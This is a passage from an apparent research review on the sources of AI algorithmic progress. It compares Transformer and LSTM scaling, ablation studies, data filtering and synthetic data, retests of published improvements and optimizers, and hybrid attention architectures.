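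Comparing the older and modern Transformers raises a similar but smaller problem. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 as negligible. If we extend the two lines anyway, the modern design's advantage grows from about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2-fold at 10²². The newer components would then contribute more, but still far less than the Transformer.

Results from 2017 offer a rough check on the extrapolated gains. The smaller version of the original Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and at that budget the fitted curves imply a gain of about 90-fold over an LSTM. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 20- to 50-fold from the translation results published at the time. Hernandez and Brown's estimate is lower still, a 9-fold gain over Google's 2016 system. But the rival systems were not plain LSTMs,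 and the figure of 50 comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks and so takes several times the compute. The 2017 results therefore support a large gain but do not confirm the fitted curves.

The LSTM may also have had a disadvantage in the experiments. Developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but there is little published work on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a recipe from 2017. Their one large improvement to it was turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. This cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two layers instead of one and got worse results. But their LSTMs sent error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers could learn from connections across 128. A better setup might narrow the gap, and they say they can't rule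 out settings that would change the exponent.

Newer work found that small batches and high momentum remove most of the difference between plain gradient descent and Adam for Transformers. Researchers had long believed that plain gradient descent was inherently worse.

On the other hand, the Transformer can make little use of its direct connections between distant words in texts of 128 tokens. Operation counts also leave out the speed of parallel training. An LSTM that needed 1,300 times the operations would probably take far more than 1,300 times as long to train on the same chips.

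Independent evidence on the exponents is mixed but mostly favourable. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs. Earlier work found no difference in exponent between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and comparisons of optimizers found none either. Changes in exponent therefore seem uncommon, as we would expect if few ideas change how well training scales.

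### Mixture-of-experts and what the total leaves out

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models could be too low. Forethought cites two studies that found gains growing with scale, one of about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP. A reader in the forum discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explained that other comparisons might understate the gain because a mixture-of-experts model needs a different amount of text per active parameter than an ordinary Transformer. An experiment that uses the same ratio for both puts the mixture-of-experts model at a disadvantage.

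Using a factor of 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold. The Transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 63%, while the combined share of all scale-dependent changes would rise to about 97%. Progress would then depend even more on growing compute but less on a single idea. Gundlach and colleagues reply that better recipes for increasing the number of experts came after the period they study, so a factor of 2 may still be right for 2023.

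Their history stops in that year and includes no experiments on data or post-training, so it leaves out reasoning training completely. These omissions matter for judging whether a few ideas explain modern AI. Anson Ho notes that AI capabilities rose over the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent pretraining methods can't explain that rise, and better data is a more likely cause, according to the review.

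Byrnes adds methods that made long inputs practical, such as reducing the memory that attention needs, and other tricks from after mid-2023. Even allowing generously for these, Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold. This estimate agrees with the ablations, but it draws mostly on the same paper.

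### Ablations at two larger sizes

Sanderson and colleagues ran separate ablations on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, both based on nanoGPT, a simple public version of GPT-2. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and recorded how many steps it took to match the baseline's final loss. A method that needed 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2.

| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
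|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They expected the first three to help equally at every scale, and the two attention methods to help more as models grew. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both attention methods did help more at larger scale, but the combined gain from the first three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

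If that decline continued, methods that look useful in small experiments would do almost nothing in large models, and the few ideas that grow with scale would account for even more of the progress. But two model sizes so close together can't establish such a trend. The runs were also short. The full-size nanoGPT trains for about 600,000 steps, and a method that speeds up early learning could look excellent after 50,000 but make little difference by the end.

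Some of the reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, its gain should therefore be at least 1, yet they report 0.96. Multi-query attention also had a slightly lower loss than the baseline, but its reported gain is 0.93. The losses are still evidence that these two methods improve with scale, but the reported gains are unreliable.

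Their results also differ from Gundlach and colleagues' on whether gains multiply. In the smaller model, the separate gains from normalization, position encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. In the larger one they multiply to 1.92, compared with a measured 1.80. These three changes apparently overlap very little, so the severe overlap in the other experiments doesn't occur in every case.

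### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy tried the opposite experiment by adding new methods to an old vision system. He rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original data had been lost, so Karpathy made a substitute from a later collection of digits. The rebuilt network got 82 of 2,007 test images wrong, compared with 102 in the original paper.

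He then added modern methods one after another:

1. A modern loss function for choosing between categories made the training errors disappear but raised the test errors slightly, to 87.
2. The AdamW optimizer, with a little weight decay, lowered them to 72.
3. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, lowered them to 43.
4. Dropout, together with a simpler activation function, lowered them to 32.

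Together, the methods cut errors by about 60%. Measured on a log scale, shifting the images accounted for more than half of the improvement and the dropout step for nearly a third. Both help a network that has memorized a small dataset, so their large effect reflects the dataset as much as the methods. They also needed more passes through the data, and training took almost four times as long. Karpathy didn't test whether the old methods could have reached 32 errors with more compute, or how much they would have needed.

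More data helped without any new methods. With about seven times as many images, the old network made 54 errors and the modernized one made 24. The modernized network's drop from 32 to 24 errors is small enough to be partly luck, unlike the larger drops.

Several well-known later ideas were of no use at this size. A miniature vision Transformer with roughly the same number of parameters and operations couldn't match the convolutional network. Karpathy considered residual connections and most normalization methods relevant only to much larger networks, so an ablation at 1989 scale would have missed their value. After the first few improvements, he was running out of easy changes and concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to go much further.

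## Experiments that separate better data from better methods

The ablations in the previous section compared methods on the same text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better text. Millidge argued in 2025 that better text explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better even though their architecture and training setup are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that tests measure.

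He also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it for questions and worked answers written by doctors, PhDs and other experts. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that laboratories value data highly, but not how much compute the data saves them. The comparison with Llama 2 is also inconclusive, because Qwen3 was trained on more text as well as better text. Millidge says that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence. To settle the matter, he suggests training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, using the same compute. He expects data to account for most of the gain.

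### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han published an experiment much like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier rated as likely to improve a model.

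Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each. They compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than by loss, because the models learned from different texts. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or text collection needed to match an older one's score.

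At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes. Patel and Han also trained every pairing of the seven recipes and seven text collections at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good recipe helped about as much on old text as on new.

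But the compute savings don't multiply in the same way. If they did, the separate gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from methods would give 44-fold together. Changing both gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. If each separate figure describes a single change to the 2019 baseline, data accounts for 92% of the logarithmic gain when it is added first but only 52% when it is added second. Data contributes more in either order, though the second margin is too small to mean much.

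The baseline also leaves out the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and every recipe in the experiment used a well-chosen model size, which removes most of the effect of the Chinchilla correction. The factor of 3.7 therefore covers only the smaller changes that came later. It provides little evidence about how much the Transformer contributed and none about reasoning training.

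Patel and Han are cautious about applying their result to large models. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a lot, while large ones may be able to learn from mediocre text without much harm. Some of the recipe changes may also help only in larger runs or with longer texts. They add that much of the research on models made big runs possible without saving any operations, and the 3.7 figure doesn't count that benefit.

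The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that this kind of text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect that different data would have done better on programming tests. One newer recipe, GPT-NeoX, scored below GPT-2 on the tests at the largest budget but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

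### Why loss leaves little room for data

Gundlach and colleagues' results seem to contradict a large role for data. The improvements they included account for all but a factor of 6.5 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, and that factor has to cover data and every other improvement they left out.

The studies measured different things, which mostly explains the contradiction. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a comparison between training algorithms, including the architecture, the optimizer and the split of compute between parameters and tokens, but not the choice of text. Both their total and the 22,000-fold estimate also rely on loss. If developers throw out nine tenths of a web scrape and keep the pages that explain things well, the resulting model may answer exam questions much better without getting any better at predicting advertisements and forum chatter. *A Bitter Lesson for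 Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which a quality filter could improve test scores without lowering the loss even on high-quality text. Methods could therefore explain most of the fall in loss while data explains most of the rise in test scores.

### Choosing which web pages to keep

The best-known controlled experiments on data fix the model and vary the text, the reverse of the usual practice. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It ran 416 experiments with standard training recipes for models of 400 million to 7 billion parameters.

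Filtering with a trained model was a key step, and the best filter was very simple. Li and colleagues trained a classifier that looks at words and pairs of words on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. They then kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. This raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. More elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether a page would be useful, did less well. Extracting the text from web pages more carefully had already added more than three points.

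A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much training compute. Better data explains only part of that difference in compute, because Meta trained its model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the point where more training of such a small model is a good use of compute. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and repeated a smaller training run, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

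A team at Apple went further in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) and chose web pages for their similarity to practice questions from the tests. They trained more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The method needed 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline to reach the same scores, and 4.7 times less than lightly cleaned web text with no further selection. When the team chose pages to match 39 other tests instead, the models still did as well as the baselines or better on the original ones. But models trained on pages matched to the standard tests lost some of their broader ability. Millidge's comparison to a child trained for an exam fits these models. A compute saving that depends on knowing the tests is less useful to someone who wants a generally capable system.

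### Whether the gains last in larger runs

The Apple team found that less filtering works better for larger models. Keeping about the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and their fitted trend predicts that the best share is about 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

Mohri and colleagues asked what happens if compute keeps growing but the supply of text doesn't. They trained models of increasing size on a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text many times. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence.

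Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 60 times the 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP needed to train a model once on that much text, by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Filtering will therefore remain useful for a long time. They also judged models mainly by loss, which tends to understate the benefit of filtering. But that benefit appears to shrink as compute grows, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to increase.

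Data still mattered in the much larger experiments that Allen-Zhu (2026) describes in *Physics of Language Models*. The 64 models had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens, so the largest took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's results for models of this size. Those trained on the Nemotron-CC collection averaged 3 points higher on standard tests than those trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection.

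Allen-Zhu tested an architectural change, Canon layers, that had a smaller effect. These layers mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, so that attention doesn't have to. Together with a small change to the position encoding, they raised the largest model's average score on 13 tests by 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because Nvidia used slightly different tests. The change looks better when measured in compute, since the model reached the same MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens, a gain of about 1.4-fold.

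In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. Allen-Zhu can't tell whether longer training or better text made the gain visible in later experiments. The earlier runs took about 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. If other improvements in methods are equally hard to detect in small experiments, the 3.7-fold estimate of the gain from recipes could be too low.

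### Synthetic data and distillation

Nemotron-CC combines filtering with rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages before another model trains on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of rewriting help. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and compared the models' average scores on 12 tests.

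Most existing methods did no better than DCLM-Baseline, which scored 13.8; rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, for instance, scored 13.1. But turning pages into questions and answers scored 14.6, and turning them into mathematical word problems with worked solutions scored 15.3. Rewriting them as tables, tutorials or FAQs also beat the baseline. One of the 12 tests consists of mathematical word problems and another of questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from training on text in the same format as the tests.

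The size of the model that did the rewriting mattered little. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion, with scores of 15.3 and 14.8. If the benefit came from passing on a strong model's knowledge, the larger one should have done better. It seems to come mostly from rearranging what the text already contains, at least for simple rewriting instructions and short training runs.

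Distillation passes on a stronger model's abilities by training a smaller model on its output. Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their output. The savings in training compute look so large partly because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT used 3% of BERT's training compute, but BERT had to be trained first, so the two together used 103%.

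Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, because gains this large could add up to the orders of magnitude that trend estimates show. He isn't fully convinced, since some of the studies in his review tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress. Better filtering could explain part of that progress, but in controlled experiments its gains are closer to twofold or fivefold in total than to tenfold a year.

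### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes also tried to divide an actual fall in training cost among its causes. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026, a model trained with *nanochat*, Andrej Karpathy's open training code, beat GPT-2's score on the 22 DataComp-LM tests. Its training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2's had seven years earlier.

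| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share of logarithmic saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5-fold | 25% |
| Optimization for particular hardware | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% |

Only the hardware figure has an outside source, an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year. Byrnes chose the other three so that the figures would multiply to 600, to show that the fall could fit a modest role for new methods, and didn't check them in detail. Data may have contributed a lot, because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, while *nanochat* learned from FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational pages, and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning.

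Later changes to *nanochat* give a small direct test. In March 2026 its developers switched to a different dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix, and the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup. The two previous improvements, which used lower numerical precision, a slightly larger model and bigger batches, had together given a 1.10-fold speedup. Including the new dataset in Byrnes's guess would bring the contribution of data to about 11-fold, close to Patel and Han's 12.0. The agreement is encouraging but adds little evidence about the frontier, because one estimate is partly a guess and both rely on similar tests and models of similar size.

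### Whether better data counts as a key idea

If data produced most of the gains in test scores after GPT-2, whether a few ideas drove progress depends on how we classify work on data. One could argue that much of the work described here applies a single idea, using one model to choose or write the training text for another. On that view, much of Patel and Han's twelvefold gain came from researchers applying that idea with increasing care.

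The details of *DataComp-LM*, however, make imitations of this idea look much less valuable. When Li and colleagues gave their classifier Wikipedia as its example of good text, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on the 22 tests. That was below the 36.9 they got with RefinedWeb, an existing dataset made with simple rules instead of such a classifier. When they replaced Wikipedia with a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the model scored 41.0. Few people would have predicted this, and human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good text. The gain came from trying many options and measuring the results, which is tuning by this report's definition.

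Filtering also doesn't meet the criterion of changing how well training scales. The Apple team's advantage over DCLM-Baseline stayed between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold across a thousandfold range of compute, and Mohri and colleagues expect the benefit of filtering to disappear eventually. None of these experiments showed anything like the exponential improvement that Sorscher and colleagues reported for pruned datasets.

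Synthetic data is a better candidate because it could let developers train larger models. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, while a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion by the Chinchilla rule. If rewriting can turn a limited stock of good text into several times as much useful text, it removes a limit on scale. Niklaus and colleagues' runs were too short to come near that limit. Patel and Han didn't study synthetic data, but they suggest comparing a model trained on rewritten versions of a small, high-quality collection with one trained on the original several times over.

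## Retests of published improvements and of rivals to the Transformer

The experiments described so far tested methods that developers had already adopted. Researchers publish many more proposed improvements than developers adopt, and nearly every paper reports a gain over the standard method. In a retest, other researchers compare old and new methods under the same conditions to see which gains hold up. Most of the gains do not, so counting published ideas greatly overstates how many matter.

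### Early retests

Before the Transformer, researchers kept proposing recurrent networks more elaborate than the LSTM and reporting new records with them. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested several designs, using an automatic search to choose each network's hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). With good settings, the standard LSTM beat the newer designs and set records on two common text collections. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion. Its plain LSTM beat far more complex networks, including one whose memory cell another AI system had designed.

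Neither study tested the Transformer, which had appeared only weeks earlier. Both correctly found that the recent designs they examined added little, but their results did not show whether a much better design existed.

Retests of image methods had similar results. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an original version from 2014. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested ways of training a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best.

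### Changes to the Transformer

In the best-known retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase at Google. Their standard model had 223 million parameters, and most variants roughly matched it in either the number of parameters or the number of operations.

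Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard Transformer's 1.838. Most of these gains were modest, and only eight exceeded 0.02. Five of those eight variants use versions of one small idea, a gated activation function. The other three add parameters but use only a few of them at a time, as in mixture-of-experts. One of the gated functions, SwiGLU, reduced compute by a factor of only 1.17 in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

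Narang and colleagues also checked whether their tests had been fair to the techniques that failed. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 more configurations of one technique that had failed, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best still had a higher loss than the standard model, 2.265 against 2.182. Several of the successful changes came from the codebase used for the retest, which suggests that some gains depend on the surrounding code and might not carry over when other people use the change in their own.

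Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 later changes. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens, and the baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the 2021 successes. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much the average score on 12 tests varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

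Only two changes clearly beat the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five were clearly worse. Zhao and colleagues required stronger evidence than usual because they were testing so many changes at once. At the usual 5% threshold, 19 useless changes would have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success. One of the two successful changes, HybridNorm, broke down during training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

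However, the results for the larger models were more favourable than the paper's title suggests. Seven other changes or combinations that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again at 3 billion, each by a larger margin than before (0.9 to 1.7 points). Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. But the margins are several times the variation they measured at the smaller size, and it is quite possible that many of these changes help a little and that the first test was too noisy to show it.

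### Optimizers and untuned baselines

Optimizers best illustrate how such claims go wrong. Most language models have used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's weights as a matrix and account for how its parameters relate to one another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten claimed speedups over AdamW, eight of them twofold.

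Many researchers tuned their own optimizer but compared it with AdamW at settings taken from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast, which is as large as most of the claimed gains.

To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals one setting at a time until no further change helped. They then measured how many more tokens AdamW needed to reach each rival's loss. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals' advantage shrank to about 1.1 times, and Muon averaged 67.0% on ten tests while AdamW averaged 67.2%. SOAP's inventors, who had tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a 1.4-fold speedup, which was closer to the retest's result than any other claim.

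Small differences in tuning matter so much because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. Also, if a researcher trains a baseline once and reports the best of 20 versions of an equally good method, that version will lead by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, by luck alone. With the variation that Zhao and colleagues measured, that is 0.4 points.

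Whether the real gains shrink with scale is still in dispute. Large models take too much compute to tune as thoroughly as small ones, so researchers predict their settings from smaller runs. Qiu and colleagues derived new rules for these predictions and found a speedup of about 1.4-fold in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the speedup quickly vanished. Wen, who led the first retest, later found a remedy too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update fixed. This trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters 20% to 30% faster than the usual method of controlling the weights, and they report in their summary that it preserves the speedups across scales.

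Much larger tests also favour the new optimizers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, contrary to Wen and colleagues' extrapolation that it would fall slightly behind at 7 billion. Its advantage was clearest with very large batches of text per update, which let more chips work in parallel. Test scores were less consistent. With Muon and doubled batches, the largest model's average programming score rose from 59.0 to 63.5, but its average mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 80.8.

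Muon's advantage may also disappear after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW gives better results after fine-tuning once a model has had enough pretraining data, and that larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. Muon, which came out of a public speed contest, probably does improve pretraining, by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, that is at most half of the twofold gain claimed for it.

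### Image networks without attention

Even if few changes to the Transformer help, quite different designs might have done the same job, in which case the Transformer would not have been a rare find.

In image recognition, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed with the leading vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat them like words. Vision Transformers had begun to replace convolutional networks around 2020, and many researchers believed that convolutional networks couldn't keep up on very large datasets. Researchers had already examined many of the new network's design choices separately but had not combined them.

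In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) directly tested the belief about large datasets. They trained convolutional networks of increasing size on a huge collection of labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. The loss fell as a power law with compute. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched published results for vision Transformers with similar compute, and the best one classified 90.4% of images correctly. Smith and colleagues didn't retrain the Transformers themselves, so they could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as the gap measured between the LSTM and the Transformer in language.

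### Recurrent rivals in language

Language is a harder test, because a model often has to retrieve an exact name or number from thousands of words earlier. Attention can do this because it keeps every earlier token available. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the text into a fixed-size memory, so their computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than to its square, as attention's does. Unlike the LSTM, they can process all the positions of a training text in parallel.

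The xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM that also trains in parallel, has been compared with the Transformer most extensively. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer at every compute budget, up to nearly 10²³ FLOP.

When Beck and colleagues gave each design the best model size for its compute budget, xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. The xLSTM's recurrent memory takes less computation than attention, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. In this comparison, the choice of design mattered mainly because it determined how large a model the budget could train.

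But Beck and colleagues include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and researchers from NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. They trained both designs with a recipe derived from the xLSTM's own, the kind of unequal tuning that retests have often exposed. Average loss also gives little weight to exact recall. Still, if a recurrent network comes anywhere near the Transformer at this scale, attention can't be the only way to close the large gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the 1997 LSTM.

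### Hybrid models

Developers of large models have mostly combined the two approaches. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) reports that leading open models increasingly use linear attention, a form of fixed-size memory, in most of their layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 have three such layers for every layer of full attention. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 also keeps full attention in only a minority of layers. The same paper adds that purely recurrent models have remained below 15 billion parameters and have shown limited ability with long texts. DeepSeek-V4.1 instead compresses earlier text and attends to selected parts of it, according to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026).

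The linear layers descend from the fast weight programmers of 1991, which add the product of each token's value and key, v kᵀ, to a memory matrix S. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5, also lets the model forget. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a variant with the update

S_new = α S_old (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. A small α fades the whole memory. The term in brackets changes only what the memory holds under the current key k. At β = 1/2 it erases that content, and as β approaches 1 it reverses its sign. Reversing the difference between two stored items swaps them, so the memory can follow a sequence of swaps. Qwen3.5 has β where this formula has 2β, so it can erase but not reverse.

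Merrill and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters to compare with their earlier Transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and the same score on MMLU with 49% fewer, which are gains of about 1.5- and 2-fold. On a test of retrieval from texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both were extended to long texts by the same method. It was slightly worse at programming after pretraining but not after the next stage of training. The comparison is inexact because a few training settings differed. Olmo 3 also used full attention in only a quarter of its layers and attention limited to nearby tokens in the rest, so the gains are over that mixture, not over a Transformer with full attention in every layer.

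Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to smaller, fully matched experiments. The exponents for the hybrid and the Transformer were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents set to 0.22, the constant that multiplies the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. The Transformer therefore needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same value of that term. By this measure the hybrid is a constant-factor improvement, unlike the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which also appeared to change the exponent. The size of the improvement is uncertain for large runs. At 10²² FLOP the predicted loss is 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

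The two kinds of layer do different jobs. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on snippets of code that swap variables and then look up an entry in a long list. The Transformer could look up entries but failed after many swaps, while the purely recurrent model could follow swaps but failed on long lists. Only the hybrid could do both together, and it needed the ability to reverse signs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found a similar division of labour in hybrid language models, where linear attention helps work out what to search for and full attention retrieves it. However, *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, for a task that chains functions, adding even exponentially many linear layers to a few layers of full attention helps very little.

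### Few important ideas or many interchangeable ones

This record may show that few ideas matter, since researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer and only a handful held up in fair tests. It may instead show that many designs would have worked and that most of the progress came from scale. Convolutional networks matched Transformers on images, and by Beck and colleagues' measurements, a recurrent network can match them on average text.

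These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the designs that perform about equally well have much in common. They all learn by backpropagation, use residual connections to support many layers, and process training examples in parallel on chips built for matrix multiplication. The 1997 LSTM lacked that parallelism and did far worse. If these shared properties are the key ideas, attention is one of several ways to build on them, and the list of essential ideas becomes shorter and more general. In long texts, however, full attention has a more specific role, in which nothing else has yet replaced it.

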